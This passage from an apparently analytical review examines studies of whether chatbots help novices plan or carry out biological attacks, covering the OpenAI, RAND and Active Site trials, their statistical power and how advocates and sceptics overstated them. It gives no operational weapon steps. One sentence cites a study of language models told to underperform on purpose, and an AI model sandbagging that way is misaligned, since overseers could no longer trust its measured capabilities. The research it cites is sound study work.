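Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations and *z* is the cut-off for the chosen threshold, 1.64 for 0.05 and 3.09 for 0.001. With 25 people, this gives 0.70 and 1.11. The exact calculation, which allows for the study's having to estimate the spread from a small sample, gives slightly larger effects:

| What counts as a test | Tests | Threshold | Effect detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 |
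|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total accuracy, one test | 1 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 54% |
| Total accuracy, each cohort separately | 2 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 41% |
| Accuracy on each task, in each cohort | 10 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 19% |
| Every measure, task and cohort | 50 | 0.001 | 1.2 | 8% |

If access to GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation, about 69 percent of people with access would score above the average person without it. With the full correction, OpenAI's study would miss an effect of that size on a given task more than nine times out of ten.

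A threshold this strict is reasonable when data are plentiful, but OpenAI had only 25 people in each group. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), a study of language models told to perform badly on purpose, used a corrected threshold of about 0.0008 with 500 answers for each test. It acknowledges that the threshold sacrifices some sensitivity.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a study would need about 50 people in each group at a significance threshold of 0.05, and about 125 at 0.001. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour. At five hours each, two groups of 125 experts would cost $125,000 in fees, before security, software and grading. OpenAI's wish to expose as few people as possible to the material may be a bigger obstacle than cost, and it is a good reason to run fewer statistical tests on a small sample.

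### A warning system that misses

OpenAI itself made the most important criticism of its statistics. It wrote that many modern statistical methods aim to limit false positives, but that in evaluating the risk of a model "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives". A false positive might lead a company to run more tests or delay a release without good reason, while a false negative might lead it to release a model that helps people make weapons. OpenAI had built the experiment as a tripwire, which gives little protection if it seldom goes off.

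If a model truly helps by 0.7 standard deviations, a single test with 25 people in each group will miss the effect 21 percent of the time at a significance threshold of 0.05 and 77 percent of the time at 0.001. The stricter threshold avoids about 5 false alarms for every 100 harmless models tested, but adds about 56 misses for every 100 models that help this much. If the two kinds of model were equally common, the stricter threshold would be worthwhile only if a false alarm were more than 11 times as bad as a miss. OpenAI thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm.

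Without the correction, 50 tests at 0.05 would raise a false alarm for almost every harmless model, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A better solution is to choose one main outcome before the study begins and test it at a threshold, perhaps 0.10 or even 0.20, that reflects the harm each kind of error could do. Researchers can still report other results as exploratory. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, follows much of this practice. It corrects for its 18 planned comparisons, treats later analyses as exploratory, and states the smallest effect it had an 80 percent chance of detecting.

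Marcus similarly wanted a follow-up with more experts and "a single preregistered test with no Bonferroni correction". OpenAI planned to use the data from this first experiment to work out how many participants later experiments would need. Its follow-up with GPT-4o did not settle the argument, because the company published pass rates without any statistical tests.

### Ruling out a harmful effect

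Marcus also objected that researchers can reject a null hypothesis but never prove it. This is a fair warning to anyone who took the result as proof that GPT-4 was harmless, but OpenAI had not claimed that and had called the uplift "not large enough to be conclusive". The objection goes too far as a general principle, because a large enough study can show that an effect is smaller than an amount chosen in advance.

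To test whether a model's help is small enough not to be a concern, researchers first choose the smallest gain that would worry them, called the margin. They then assume that the model helps by at least that much, instead of starting from the usual assumption that it doesn't help. They clear the model only if the upper end of the confidence interval falls below the margin. A small, noisy study therefore fails to clear the model, even though it would produce a reassuring null result under the ordinary rule.

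OpenAI's footnote makes it possible to apply the rule roughly to the experts. If their gain of 0.88 points was significant in a one-sided test, it was at least 1.68 standard errors. The upper limit of a one-sided 95 percent interval is 1.68 standard errors above the estimate, so it was at most twice 0.88, or 1.76 points. In that case, the study ruled out an average gain of two points for experts. It could have ruled out a gain of one point only if the scores had a standard deviation below about 0.25, which is improbably small.

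Suppose the margin were one point and the standard deviation were 1.85. If the model added nothing, a study would need about 43 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect was below the margin. If the model added half a point, the study would need about 170 in each group, because the true effect would be half as far from the margin. Evaluators who want to show that a slightly helpful model falls below the margin will therefore need large studies or more consistent scoring.

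Choosing the margin is the hard part, and OpenAI admitted that it did not know how much improvement would be dangerous. Some later studies at least compare their results with a stated threshold instead of with zero. Gupta and colleagues ran a trial with 527 red teams and 67 subject experts. They reported that uplift was below their threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons, and that biology was the least concerning of the four fields.

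Others still treat a null result from a small study as reassuring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether a pre-release version of the Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than another model, Kimi K3, did. The result was not statistically significant, and the sample was small and contained an outlier large enough to matter. The report concludes from this that neither model offers "material bio uplift". *BT-APE* (2026), a paper on writing prompts automatically, is more careful with its own null result. It calculates that one of its tests had only about a 16 percent chance of detecting the effect observed, and says that there may be no effect or that the study was too small to find one. Without a confidence interval and a margin for what counts as a negligible difference, the Beam trial supports only the same conclusion.

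## How each camp used the studies

Companies and campaigners made public claims about chatbots and biological attacks before anyone had published a controlled study. After the studies appeared, people in both camps often claimed more than the results supported, as did some of the people who had worked on the studies.

### Warnings to the Senate

When Amodei testified in July 2023, the MIT exercise was the only one of the three studies in print, and he did not cite it. He relied on Anthropic's unpublished red-teaming, which he said had found "the first, nascent signs of risk". He forecast that AI systems might supply every missing step within two or three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". The Washington Times (2023) omitted this condition from the opening of its report, which said Anthropic was warning that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of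 bioweapons". Advocates of regulation also repeated the forecast, as in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

Amodei used the findings to argue that models should have to pass tests before release, and accepted that this requirement might slow AI development substantially. He offered little public evidence for so large a step, beyond saying that the officials and research institutes Anthropic had briefed all "found our results disquieting".

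Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gave a few more details the next day. The company thought a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor and let him do things he otherwise could not, though both effects were probably small so far. It also listed a comparison with a search engine as "a very important experiment" for the future. Anthropic had therefore announced a conclusion about uplift before measuring it. Its experts may have been right, but they were guessing what other people would find difficult.

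Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that worked on both the RAND and OpenAI studies, gave a fuller account of this kind of testing. Amodei had not named his experts, but in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum on 6 December that Anthropic had hired his firm to red-team its models. Gryphon wrote several dozen questions covering the whole process of making a weapon and asked each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes, but answered almost every question accurately "at least sometimes".

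Requiring only one right answer in ten tries is a generous standard, because a model that is right one time in five will meet it about 89 percent of the time. A beginner, unlike a virologist, may not be able to tell which answer is right. Gryphon also tested older versions of the models and found them significantly worse, which is good evidence that the models were improving. Casagrande acknowledged that the red-teaming alone could not show whether a chatbot was a better source than a search engine or a library.

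For that comparison he cited the RAND study, seven weeks before RAND published its scores. He told senators that teams with an LLM had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one, while the scientific side was "not significantly different". The final report by Mouton and colleagues shows no significant difference in operational scores, with a p-value of 0.41 for all the chatbot cells and 0.14 for the cells with LLM A, which did best.

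Casagrande may have seen provisional scores, or he may have meant LLM A and used "significantly" to mean "noticeably". But next to "not significantly different", the word reads as a statistical claim. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams, and he described the lack of large controlled comparisons as a major shortcoming of Gryphon's work. Even so, anyone who relied on his statement would have believed that a controlled experiment had already detected uplift.

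### SecureBio's case for restrictions

On 2 February 2024, two days after OpenAI published its experiment, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio sent advice to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency writing guidance under Biden's executive order. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), who had all worked on the hackathon paper, cited the RAND and OpenAI studies and wrote that current models "do not seem to significantly increase biological risk". It was fair-minded to include this in a letter asking for stricter rules, but the statement claimed more than either study showed, since both could have missed a moderate effect.

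They also recommended testing each model twice before release, once with its safeguards and once after further training had removed them. They suggested that standards might bar a developer from releasing the weights if the model stayed below a danger threshold in the first test but exceeded it in the second. They cited the hackathon paper for this. Another proposal was for government agencies to host some models and check the identity of anyone who wanted to use them.

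The null results don't contradict this proposal, because it applies to any future model that crosses the threshold and doesn't assume current models are dangerous. But the letter gives no figure for the threshold, and most of the tests it recommends measure what a model can do by itself, such as answering multiple-choice questions or solving biology problems. A model might do very well on these and still add little to what its users could find online. A government could therefore restrict a model under such a rule without anyone having measured uplift. Esvelt and colleagues separately recommended red-team exercises with people of varied skill, and gave RAND's and OpenAI's comparisons with an internet-only baseline as examples.

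When Esvelt spoke to the California Assembly on 27 May 2025, he had to explain null results that legislators might have heard about. On one slide of *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, Esvelt (2025) imagined a listener objecting that the measured uplift was small. "In early 2024, that was (arguably) true!" he answered. He thought the models' errors and users' lack of skill in questioning them were still limiting misuse. Casagrande had predicted in 2023 that, unless someone prevented it, the next year's models would make few enough errors to support a scientific project of many steps. On Esvelt's account, that prediction had not come true.

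Esvelt responded to the two studies by arguing that models had since improved a great deal, and cited tests in which they outscored virologists on questions from the virologists' own specialities. Unlike the studies, those tests measured what models know rather than how much they help people. He expected substantial uplift within one to three years if progress continued at the same rate.

Esvelt's slides on the individual studies are among the extras after the main talk. In them he wrote that OpenAI had found no significant increase, "but evidence of equivalence is also not significant", which is more accurate than most summaries from either camp. He also acknowledged that the hackathon had no internet-only control. But he got some details wrong. He wrote that OpenAI's participants had one hour each, when they had up to five and typically took about three, and that the hackathon had 20 participants,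 when it had 17. He also attributed the success of RAND's black cell to a "security mindset", whereas RAND had credited careful reading of the scientific literature.

He made fairly modest requests of the legislators: protection for whistleblowers, safety tests with public reports, and liability. He didn't list a ban on open weights, although he warned on an extra slide that he saw no foreseeable way to secure future open models that give world-leading scientific advice.

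### From "no significant difference" to "no risk"

Sceptics were making a simple version of the marginal-risk argument before RAND published any scores. In December 2023 Politico quoted Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying "this is stuff that you can literally Google and find online". Mouton and colleagues quote the remark in a note to their final report, next to a similar comment from one of their own teams. That team complained that its chatbot would not give specifics "even though it's all public online", so its comment was about a refusal as much as a lack of new information. They also describe their findings on availability as consistent with a law review article that Raji co-wrote.

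Raji was largely right about availability, as RAND and OpenAI both found, though that doesn't settle how much a chatbot helps a beginner.

Once RAND had its scores, its finding became stronger with each retelling, and the first retellings were RAND's own:

| Wording | Where it appears | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| "no statistically significant difference" in the plans | Key findings of the report | The published scores |
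| No "substantial advantage" identified, within the limits of the method | Last paragraph of the report | The published scores, if "substantial" means about a point or more |
| LLMs "do not substantially increase the risks" of attack planning | Key findings of the report | The same, for models without safeguards as well |
| AI "Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk" of an attack | Headline of the press release | The same, plus evidence about the laboratory work |
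| LLMs "do not increase the risk" of an attack | RAND, as quoted by Walsh | A confidence interval with no positive values, when RAND's ran up to +0.80 |

The news site DailyAI mistook the headline of the press release for the title of RAND's report, which it discussed under the heading "We're OK for now". It said the report had confirmed the assessment of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released Llama-2. LeCun had responded to RAND's interim report in November 2023 by conceding that a chatbot might save someone a little time compared with a search engine, but asking whether that person would then know how to do "the hard lab work". RAND's scores fit his first point reasonably well, but they could not confirm the second because nobody in the study did any laboratory work.

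Andrew Ng had made the same point as LeCun in a written statement to a Senate forum, comparing it to the difference between planning to win an Olympic medal and winning one. Mouton and colleagues cite him on this point when explaining the limits of their study. Ng's side described OpenAI's result less carefully. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article in The Batch, the newsletter of Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, correctly reports the gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points and notes that they were not significant. But its opening sentence says GPT-4 poses "negligible additional risk", and it later says the model gave people no more information than they could have found through a web search.

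OpenAI had not shown either of these things. A gain of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale isn't obviously negligible, and the study was too small to establish that the true gain was near zero. The article calls the result "a welcome antidote" to fears spread by "AI alarmists", including the fear of human extinction. But most people who worry about extinction are worried about later systems, and a test of GPT-4 is weak evidence about those. The article is more persuasive when it suggests that, if the web is as useful to an attacker as GPT-4, people should consider taking some of the material off the web.

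Journalists described the OpenAI study in both ways, sometimes within one article. In the headline of *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon*, The Independent wrote that OpenAI "says it probably won't happen", although OpenAI had not estimated the chance of an AI-assisted weapon. In *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon*, Gizmodo treated the gains as real and joked that ChatGPT made bioterrorism only a little easier. It also reported a gain of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale as "8.8%", which is the gain as a share of the whole scale. For someone who would otherwise have scored 5, 0.88 points is an improvement of nearly 18 percent.

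OpenAI contributed to the confusion by saying, in a sentence quoted by Gizmodo, that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". "At most" suggests an upper limit, but OpenAI's figures were averages from small samples, so the true gain could have been well above them.

The word "significantly" caused more trouble, because it can mean "by a large amount" or "by more than chance would easily explain". In January 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises the US Congress, concluded that LLMs "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* quotes this to support its own reading of the studies. The commission probably meant "by a large amount", because its stated reason was that chatbots provide nothing beyond what is already on the internet. SecureBio's letter to NIST is harder to interpret, because it makes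 a similar claim about risk and cites two studies that reported statistical tests.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, took a more careful position in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting the models or to rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Two small studies with null results could not have supported a much stronger conclusion.

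### Readers who did not fit their camp

Marcus is best known for arguing that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do. He accused OpenAI of understating the danger after its study reported that GPT-4 made little difference. The two positions are compatible, since in both cases he distrusted a company's account of its own product.

Some effective altruists were among the first to publicise the RAND result. The Effective Altruism Forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* appeared on 26 January 2024, the day after RAND's announcement. Its writer took the title from a similar post on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers. "Finds no effect" overstates the result in the same way sceptics did, though this community had more reason than most to notice the overstatement.

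Writers on biosecurity also disagree about what OpenAI's experiment found. Some have cited it with the MIT exercise as evidence that AI can help people plan attacks, and treated RAND's study as evidence against this. Others, including SecureBio, cite the OpenAI and RAND studies together as evidence that AI doesn't help much. The first group relies on the direction of the difference in OpenAI's results, and the second on whether it was statistically significant. Writers can avoid choosing between these readings by reporting the size of the gain along with its uncertainty.

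### Funding and independence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which had funded the hackathon study, was also backing a network of policy staff in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, said the story was about an organisation with billionaire backers and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic that was "covertly wielding influence". Raji told Politico that the network's attention to speculative harms was almost a caricature of the problems people actually face. She objected to the choice of subject, so her criticism would apply equally to a perfectly designed study of bioweapons.

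That December, Politico described RAND, which had also received Open Philanthropy money, as a think tank that had ties to technology billionaires and had helped shape Biden's executive order. On 14 December the leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, urging it to be careful about how it funded AI safety research. Politico presented the letter as a warning about a grant to RAND. Mouton and colleagues quote the committee's press release in their report and offer their study as a contribution to the "quantitative metrics, test methods, and accountability tools" it mentions.

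RAND addresses doubts about its independence in a general statement at the back of the report, where it promises rigorous review, mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest, and disclosure of who funds its published research. The report's funding note lists only "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and names no donors, so readers can't tell whether Open Philanthropy helped pay for this study. RAND also thanks unnamed AI laboratories for access to the models, and those companies had an interest in the result too.

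RAND's null result is some evidence against the suspicion that its funder or chief executive steered the study. Open Philanthropy, the funder, was worried about AI and pandemics, and Amodei had cited RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, as having raised similar concerns with the Senate in March 2023. If either had steered the study towards the answer they expected, it would presumably have found that chatbots were dangerous. The prospect of further grants is no reason to doubt the null result in particular, since a finding of danger and a null result with a call for continued monitoring could both attract funding.

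OpenAI had a similar conflict of interest, since it was testing a product it sold. Gizmodo suggested that the company published the study to calm policymakers after the executive order. But OpenAI also had reasons to emphasise danger, because fear of bioweapons makes its safety work look necessary and strengthens the case for restricting competitors who release their models' weights. OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered the suspicion directly, but it took precautions against bias, such as using outside graders who did not know which participants had GPT-4. It also chose to include the footnote that Marcus used against it. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI left out the p-value for total accuracy and did not name a main outcome in advance, so readers had to trust the company on choices that a conflict of interest could have influenced.

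SecureBio had a clear interest in the advice it gave NIST. In its letter, it said it had expanded its technical team to study AI misuse, and it recommended that developers carry out the kinds of tests such a team could design. Its recommendation on open weights cites a paper by its own staff. This doesn't show that the advice is bad, since people who understand a danger often work on it for a living. SecureBio also reported the null results in the same letter, though leaving them out would have made its case look stronger. In California, Esvelt opened with slides headed "Personal history/bias" about his earlier work with gene drives and mirror bacteria, which is unusual for a witness to volunteer.

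Anthropic, which sells access to models it keeps on its own servers, might gain if governments restricted open-weight models, while Meta had the opposite interest. Nearly everyone in the dispute had a commercial stake, so a stake alone is not a good reason to dismiss an argument.

The two best-known null results, from RAND and OpenAI, do not come from wholly separate groups, because Gryphon Scientific worked on both studies. It helped design and run RAND's study and supplied red-teamers and adjudicators for it. It also designed and graded the tasks in OpenAI's study. If Gryphon misjudged which steps stop attackers, or what a workable answer looks like, both studies could have had the same flaw, and recruiting more participants would not have corrected it.

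It is harder to argue that Gryphon pushed the results in a particular direction, because its possible biases point in opposite directions. Casagrande had told senators that he was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models were, and a firm that sells biosecurity testing does better when people are worried. Both would favour an alarming result, while a wish to please a client like OpenAI would favour a reassuring one. Casagrande disclosed his firm's work for Anthropic and its part in the RAND study, and there is no sign that Gryphon hid its involvement. Few firms in 2023 had experts in both virology and biosecurity who could run such tests, which may be why Gryphon worked on several of them. The best check would be for a team independent of Gryphon to write its own tasks and see whether it gets a similar result.

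### The Peppin review

Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere and twelve co-authors give the most systematic statement of the sceptical view in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which they presented in June 2025 at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They describe research on AI and biological risk as "nascent", often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. They conclude that current LLMs and specialised biological design tools do not pose an immediate risk.

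For LLMs, the review compares the MIT exercise, the RAND and OpenAI studies, and a test of Claude 3 that Anthropic reported in the model's documentation. It notes that Gryphon took part in all but the MIT exercise. The comparison's caption says that every study with an internet baseline found "a non-significant increase in risk", but this is true only of the OpenAI study. RAND's chatbot cells scored slightly lower than its internet-only cells, and the entry for Claude 3 lists "minor uplift" of unclear statistical significance.

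The review's two main conclusions are also in tension. Peppin and his co-authors are justified in writing that the available evidence does not support popular concerns, because this describes only the evidence. Their claim that current models pose no immediate risk needs either better studies or a separate argument, because if the existing studies are too few and too weak to show that chatbots are dangerous, they are also too weak to show that chatbots are safe.

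They also argue that information is an early step, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Some estimates suggest only about 30,000 people in the world have that skill. But they say they know of no empirical study of how better information affects the later steps. Without one, nobody can say how far those obstacles would limit the harm from a more helpful chatbot.

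The review recommends studying the whole process of making and using a weapon, and concentrating on models built or trained for biology instead of all general-purpose ones. It largely agrees with SecureBio that the evidence is poor. They differ most over testing requirements. The review advises governments against requiring tests that lack a sound method, while SecureBio wanted developers to test their models before every release even though the methods were still immature.

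Critics can fairly point out that some of the review's authors had a stake in the debate. Three worked at Cohere and one at Mistral AI, and both companies have released model weights. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani had also led the work on the marginal-risk framework, so the sceptical papers shared authors, much as the warnings did. The review lists its authors' employers on the first page, and the authors from outside the two companies came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that often criticises AI companies. The caption is wrong regardless of who wrote it.

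Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the review, but two other publications bear on its conclusions. In a small controlled study described in Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, novices with the company's newest model did somewhat better on weapon-related tasks than novices without it. The review's comparison omits this result, which doesn't clearly contradict the review because even the best plan written with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, object to the kind of reassurance the review offers, arguing that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they count on attackers' lack of practical skill or rely on inadequate tests.

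## Whether written answers predict laboratory success, and how much uplift would matter

The early studies judged what people wrote or reported, and none tested whether anyone could do the laboratory work. If people with good written answers usually fail in the laboratory, a chatbot could raise scores a great deal without making an attack much more likely. If most of them succeed, even the modest gains in OpenAI's experiment would be worrying.

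### Can laboratory skill be put into words?

The usual reason for expecting people with good written answers to fail in the laboratory is that the work requires tacit knowledge, which is learned through practice and hard to write down. The podcaster Rob Wiblin has called this argument probably the "most intelligent, most reasonable response" to fears that science is spreading dangerous information.

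In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley supports the argument with cases from the Soviet weapons programme. Scientists in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive written instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce the weapon until some of its designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the whole effort took five. A smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

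She expects chatbots to have the same limits as written instructions. Beginners cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong, and even correct advice does not give them manual skill or adapt a method to local equipment. She also argues that some tacit knowledge is unconscious and some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, so it is not just a set of tips nobody has written down yet.

The Soviet cases are good evidence that documents alone can be useless even to professionals. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, which, unlike documents, can answer questions, though less reliably than a visiting colleague. Stepnogorsk was also trying to manufacture a weapon on an industrial scale, a bigger job than producing a small amount of virus in a laboratory.

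Brent and McKelvey want safety assessors to stop counting on tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to the blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that a model could give verbal guidance on each. Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who learned enough chemistry from the internet to build a bomb for his 2011 attack. His notes describe repeated troubleshooting. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry harder than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses.

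They then questioned three models from 2024 about producing live poliovirus, as a test case for other viruses, and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded from this that the models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

That conclusion goes well beyond the test. Brent and McKelvey asked the questions themselves, so their dialogues show what a model can tell people who know what to ask. Their published summary mentions no novices, no comparison with a search engine and no laboratory work. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, raises the objection about laboratory work in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

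Breivik is a counterexample to the claim that complicated technical work always requires training. But he is one case, chosen because he succeeded, and people who try something similar and give up rarely leave a record. He also had no chatbot. If a determined amateur can learn this much from the internet alone, the internet-only baseline is higher than sceptics assume, and a chatbot has less to add.

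### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Both sides were predicting what novices would do in a laboratory, and earlier hands-on studies had been too small or too short to test those predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The team recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Half studied a biological science. The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

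Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The team told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

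Four of the people with chatbots (5.2 percent) and five of those with only the internet (6.6 percent) succeeded. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between. Two more successes in the chatbot group would have given it the higher rate.

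The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, which 68.8 percent managed with chatbots and 55.3 percent without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). The chatbot group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

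Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that chatbots would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95 percent chance of lying inside that interval. The researchers also estimated a chance of about 85 percent that chatbots help at all.

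Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and they label it post hoc. It deserves less weight than the registered outcome, much as OpenAI's uncorrected result for total accuracy does. But it agrees with the step-by-step results, and modest help is a more plausible reading of the whole trial than no help.

### Which early faults the trial repaired

The design addressed most of the objections to the earlier studies. It included an internet-only group, with chatbots blocked on participants' devices and on the network. Only four members of that group reported occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The researchers randomly assigned individuals, whereas RAND had assigned teams, and they offered everyone in the chatbot group the same models, without the filters that companies use to block dangerous answers. Staff tested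 samples without knowing who had submitted them. The study also had a single main outcome, which Marcus had wanted in OpenAI's study.

The trial was still too small. Its planners chose the number of participants expecting about 19 percent of the internet-only group and 40 percent of the chatbot group to finish the core tasks. Only about 6 percent finished, so the trial lost most of its statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

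The study also left out parts of the process that might matter most. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Some tasks were easier than their real equivalents. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst the best models could do, because newer models and specialised tools may give more help.

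Two funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies) and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

### Why both camps can cite it

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, reads the main result as showing no meaningful improvement on the whole sequence, even for work much simpler than making a weapon. She adds that the steps have to succeed one after another. If an attack takes seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of working, it succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, and help with one or two steps makes little difference.

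The arithmetic is right, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. If a chatbot raised the chance of success at one of the seven steps from 50 to 71 percent, or 1.42 times as high, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8 to 1.1 percent. If it did this at every step, the chance would be about 9 percent, nearly twelve times the original 0.8 percent. A modest gain at every step could therefore be more dangerous than a large gain at one. Hong and colleagues' data show no sign of such compounding. For the three core tasks together, their statistical model estimated a gain of 1.32 times, whereas three separate gains of 1.42 times would multiply to 2.9. Steps in a real project also aren't independent, because someone who is good at one is likely to be good at the next.

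People who worry about chatbots can cite the 1.4 estimate and the faster progress, and point out that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the data suggest "with some confidence" that the chatbots had no large effect, but that measuring the effect precisely would take more participants.

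Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that chatbots would more than double the success rate, from 12 percent to 27 percent. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's leaders reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat when they saw the result. This was reasonable, because the result is hard to reconcile with the forecast, although it did not show that chatbots are useless in a laboratory.

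Its evidence on tacit knowledge is mixed too. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to depend on a mentor. That supports Brent and McKelvey on this task, although these participants learned from the internet, not from a chatbot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because watching someone perform a task conveys what text leaves out.

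Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with chatbots came to think less of them, while those without became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to determine whether the novices failed because they lacked manual skill or because the chatbots misled them. A better chatbot would be of limited help if the problem was manual skill, but newer models might change the result if the chatbots had misled the novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) published the reanalysis on 6 November in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

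Rodriguez and colleagues looked at how people chose which materials to combine and by what method, a decision made at a computer that needs no manual skill. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the chatbot group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but many had asked for several things at once, with the right ones among them. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt, 27 had the wrong materials and four more had the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

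The success rate at the laboratory step may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), compared with the 21 percent (12 of 56) implied by the earlier count. If the other 31 people had received correct advice and done equally well, about 25 of the 77 would have completed this task. This estimate is probably too high, because people who made the right choice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that no one can know whether the others would have failed later anyway.

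They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they suggest that future trials could show greater uplift. This forecast is sensible, but it is based on checking the models' advice, and the 2025 trial gives reason not to assume that better advice produces proportionately more success. Estimating the uplift would also require knowing how often the internet-only group chose correctly.

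Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

### Much better on paper

Written tests are quicker, and models have become much better at them. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its collaborators published in April 2025. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting experiments, so they come closer to testing practical know-how than a textbook quiz does. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and, as METR notes, beat 94 percent of the experts in their own fields. By 2026 the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times.

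The same article reports that biology novices who took the test with the help of chatbots scored 28 percent. That was better than the experts, but about half the score of the latest models working alone. The novices may have used older models, which could explain part of the gap. Still, a user evidently doesn't automatically score as well as the model. People may ask the wrong question, leave out information the model needs, or reject a correct answer.

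In the study by Hong and colleagues, 40 percent of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and people who used the chatbots more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reasonably describes the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

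OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also published on 6 November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that require an AI agent to interpret raw experimental results. OpenAI says existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Using raw results should make the scores more relevant to real experiments, but the test doesn't measure how much the agent would help a person because the agent works alone.

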